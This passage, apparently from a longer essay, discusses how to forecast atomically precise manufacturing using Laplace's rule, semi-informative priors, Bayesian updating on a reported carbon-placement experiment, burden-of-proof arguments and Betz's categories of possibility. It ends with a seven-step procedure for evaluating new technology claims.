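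(0.5 × 1/41) / (0.5 × 1/41 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/42

That is about 2.4%. Multiplying by 10/51 gives a chance of about 0.5% for the next ten years at the old pace.

The fall from 20% to 0.5% looks too steep, and the cause is Laplace's starting assumption. If every value of p is equally likely, the average is one half, so anyone who thought the technology was possible in 1986 should have given it a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, which no sensible person did. Forty years of failure seem to show that the technology is impossible only because the rule assigns such a high probability to early success.

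Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found severe problems of this kind when he applied Laplace's rule to AI that could do nearly all human mental work. His alternative, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is one in k, the formula becomes:

m/(n + m + k − 1)

Setting k to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

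The table compares it with an illustrative first-year chance of one in 300.

| Starting assumptions | Next decade at the old pace | Next decade with 400 years' worth of effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 in the first year, certainly possible | 20% | 91% |
| 1 in 2 in the first year, 50% chance of being impossible | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1 in 300 in the first year, certainly possible | 3% | 54% |
| 1 in 300 in the first year, 50% chance of being impossible | 1% | 25% |

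Every row uses the same record of 40 years of failure, yet the answers range from 0.5% to 91%. Davidson's results also varied, with a central estimate of about 8% for AI of this kind by 2036 and a range of 1% to 18% under other plausible inputs.

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested using the same starting assumptions for other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading. Another reader, in the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the method "useless" because no technology has a clear first trial. That complaint is fair for APM, because the estimate depends heavily on the start date. Laplace's rule gives a 13% chance of success in the next ten years if we count from Feynman's 1959 lecture, but 36% if we count from about 2009, when the Ottawa company began work.

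Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort, because a year in which three people worked on a problem counts as much as a year in which 300 did. Counts of published papers can be misleading too. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the Ottawa researchers, says that patent applications took the place of journal articles for years, so a count of papers would have missed most of that work.

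The 400-year figure also depends on what limits the research. If experiments are the limit and AI makes them only four times as fast, the decade amounts to 40 years' worth of effort, and the 91% falls to 49%.

Laplace's rule also ignores partial progress. At the end of 2025, after 39 failures, it gave a 20.0% chance of success in the next ten years. At the end of 2026 it would give 19.6%, even though the Ottawa team reported placing carbon atoms that year. It would also count fusion's energy gain in 2022 as another failure, because nobody had a fusion power station. The rule is most useful when forecasters have only a record of failures, and they should use measurable results once researchers have them.

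### What one experiment should change

The carbon experiment should change our confidence in some claims much more than in others. The table shows how someone might have divided the possibilities into three cases before the results. The third column gives the chance, in each case, that a company would have reported results like these by 2026. All the starting numbers are invented.

| Case | Before | Chance of such results | After |
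| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools can't reliably bond atoms at chosen sites | 40% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Tools can, but a nanofactory is infeasible | 30% | 50% | 48.7% |
| A nanofactory is feasible | 30% | 50% | 48.7% |

The last column is each starting figure multiplied by the chance of the results in that case, then divided by the sum of the three products, 0.308. The probability that positional bonding can't work falls from 40% to under 3%. The other two cases each become 1.6 times as likely as before, but they remain equally likely because the results were equally likely in both.

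A forecast of the date changes even less in absolute terms. If one percentage point of the original 30% was for a nanofactory within ten years, that also grows by a factor of 1.6, to 1.6%. The true increase might be somewhat larger, since early results like these would probably have appeared if nanofactories were close, but it would still be small.

The size of the update also depends on what someone believed beforehand. Someone who already accepted mechanical chemistry on single atoms, as Philip Moriarty did, might have given the first case 5% and a nanofactory the same 30%. The experiment would then raise the nanofactory estimate from 30% to less than 32%.

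The 2% in the table is the chance that the results are mistaken, which is the problem of the flawed argument again. If it were 10%, because one company did all the work and nobody has repeated it, the figure for the first case would fall only to about 12%. Replication by another laboratory would so be valuable even if it found nothing new.

Blue and colleagues write that their method brings closer the technologies that people had considered infeasible because they require every atom to be placed exactly as designed. It's reasonable to claim progress, but the claim doesn't establish how much more is needed. Cowie and colleagues write that building upwards from a surface requires reliable placement at chosen sites and repeated operations on what is already there. Their results go a long way towards the first requirement on silicon, but only make a start on the second.

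Some future results would be much more useful for predicting dates. A tool that reloads itself would remove one of the largest known obstacles. Blue and colleagues also hope to use building blocks other than carbon pairs, and success with several would suggest that more reactions are usable than Smalley thought. A steady rise in the number of atoms placed per day would finally give forecasters a trend to extend.

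### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, people often argue about who has the burden of proof. The climate scientist Judith Curry describes two approaches in *What's the worst case?* (2019).

Requiring confirmation that a disaster is possible puts the burden of proof on the person who claims it is, while requiring refutation puts it on the person who denies it.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* sides with Drexler unless physicists broadly agree that his designs, and everything sufficiently like them, can't work. It adds that ordinary robot factories able to copy themselves would have much the same effect, and cites an estimate that they could double in about five weeks. But a commenter guesses that a machine shop would need around five years to replicate most of its own contents, even without making its electronics. Growing a millionfold takes 20 doublings,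 which is about two years at the first rate and a century at the second. So even if someone shows that self-copying machines are possible, we would still know almost nothing about when they would matter.

A burden of proof is a rule for acting while the evidence is inconclusive, and it doesn't change the evidence. It makes sense to set the burden according to the proposed action. Banning a field needs much more justification than spending a little money to monitor it, for which a plausible concern is enough.

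### Reasoning from possibilities

The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *What's the worst case?* (2010) that some systems, such as the global climate, are too poorly understood for reliable probabilities, and that forecasters should distinguish several types of possibility instead. By "possible" he means consistent with what we know. As Curry summarises his scheme, a verified possibility is one that someone has shown to be consistent with existing knowledge, while an unverified possibility is one that nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible.

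His method might sort some of the claims about molecular machines like this:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular machines can build to instructions | Verified | Ribosomes do it |
| A tool can place carbon at chosen sites on cold silicon | Verified, if the Ottawa results hold up | Hundreds of reported trials |
| A nanofactory can copy itself | Unverified | Nobody has shown that all the parts could work together, or that they couldn't |
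| A perpetual-motion machine can power a factory | Impossible | It would break the laws of thermodynamics |

Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, describes the mistake of treating an unverified possibility as impossible. In 2001, for example, the UN's climate panel based its range for future sea levels entirely on models that left out an important way for polar ice sheets to melt, so it ignored higher levels that nobody had ruled out. A reader would make the same mistake by taking the Royal Society's failure to find evidence for molecular assemblers as evidence that they can't exist.

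It is also a mistake to think that refuting every known version of an idea refutes the idea, since someone may think of another. This supports the point in *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* that the number of possible designs is huge. But Betz is just as hard on optimists. A simulation that relies on unrealistic assumptions, as many do, doesn't show that something is possible. Something can also be possible without being achievable. For example, the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, but nobody can make it so. Betz criticises the environmental group WWF for presenting a scenario of a world run on renewable energy by 2050 as proof that people could achieve it.

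Philosophers disagree about how far to take this approach. Corey Dethier's *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* accepts that possibilities may sometimes be better than probabilities, but argues that scientists should decide case by case. Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* defends the use of possibilities but rejects the common view that anything not known to be excluded counts as possible. Under that view, people must take more possibilities seriously when they know less. Katzav would require a possibility to fit knowledge that at least approximates how the world basically works.

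For APM, the spread from 0.5% to 91% supports Betz's distrust of precise numbers. But a funder can't use his categories to decide whether nanofactories deserve more attention than pandemics, since both involve disasters that nobody has ruled out. Even a rough range of probabilities is more useful for that decision, as long as the forecaster explains which assumptions produce the low and high ends.

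### Does every unrefuted disaster deserve resources?

If a possible disaster needs attention until someone refutes it, people with vivid imaginations could demand unlimited money. Betz accepts something like this rule for the climate.

*What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* argues that if scientists can't find a firm upper limit on warming, governments should cut emissions even more drastically. This reasoning is easier to defend for the climate than for speculative technologies, because the causes of warming and the ways to reduce it are known. There is no limit to the technologies people can imagine, and the precautions against them may conflict.

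Two replies narrow the demand. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* discusses testing whether the alternative could lead to an equally terrible outcome. If it could, the mere possibility of disaster favours neither choice. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to, so the worries cancel out. Nanofactories have a proposed mechanism, so this reply isn't enough to dismiss them.

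*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for taking AI risk seriously because a very large potential disaster lowers the bar for concern. It answers the worry that this reasoning relies on tiny probabilities by noting that people's estimates of the chance of AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer is weaker for nanotechnology, where published estimates go as low as 0.01%. But even a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, which is too many to ignore.

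But a funder needs to know how much spending would reduce a risk, as well as how many deaths to expect from it. A programme that cut that 0.01% by a tenth would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If nobody can think of a programme that would cut it at all, spending more achieves nothing. Open Philanthropy gave APM a low priority largely for this reason.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed guarding against the worst case only when the threat is realistic, reliable probabilities are missing, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people would give up little by being cautious. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting these conditions, because chemists could still make useful mirror molecules if everyone agreed not to build the whole organism. A ban on moving atoms with microscopes would mean giving up much more, since the same work may lead to better electronics, and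 the danger is much further off. Monitoring that work for signs of rapid progress would mean giving up very little.

### A procedure for new claims

1. State the claim precisely enough that someone could later judge it true or false. Include a date, what the technology must do and how well it must do it.
2. Ask what each piece of evidence supports: that physics allows the technology, that a design exists, that a path leads to it, that the path is short, or that the result would be decisive.
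3. Write down what you would believe without the main physical argument. Then decide how likely the argument is to be sound, and combine the figures with the formula for flawed arguments. Count two arguments separately only if they don't share an assumption.
4. Choose a starting date, a measure of effort and a first-year chance of success before calculating anything from the record. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices, and keep the whole range.
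5. When a new result appears, ask how likely it was if the claim is true and how likely it was if the claim is false. If the two answers are close, change your estimate very little.
6. Keep the chance that the technology is feasible, the chance that it arrives by the date and the chance that it causes a disaster as separate numbers, so that new evidence can change the right one.
7. List the actions you are considering and check which would still be worthwhile if your estimate were ten times too high or too low. Start with those, and write down which experimental result would make you reconsider the rest.
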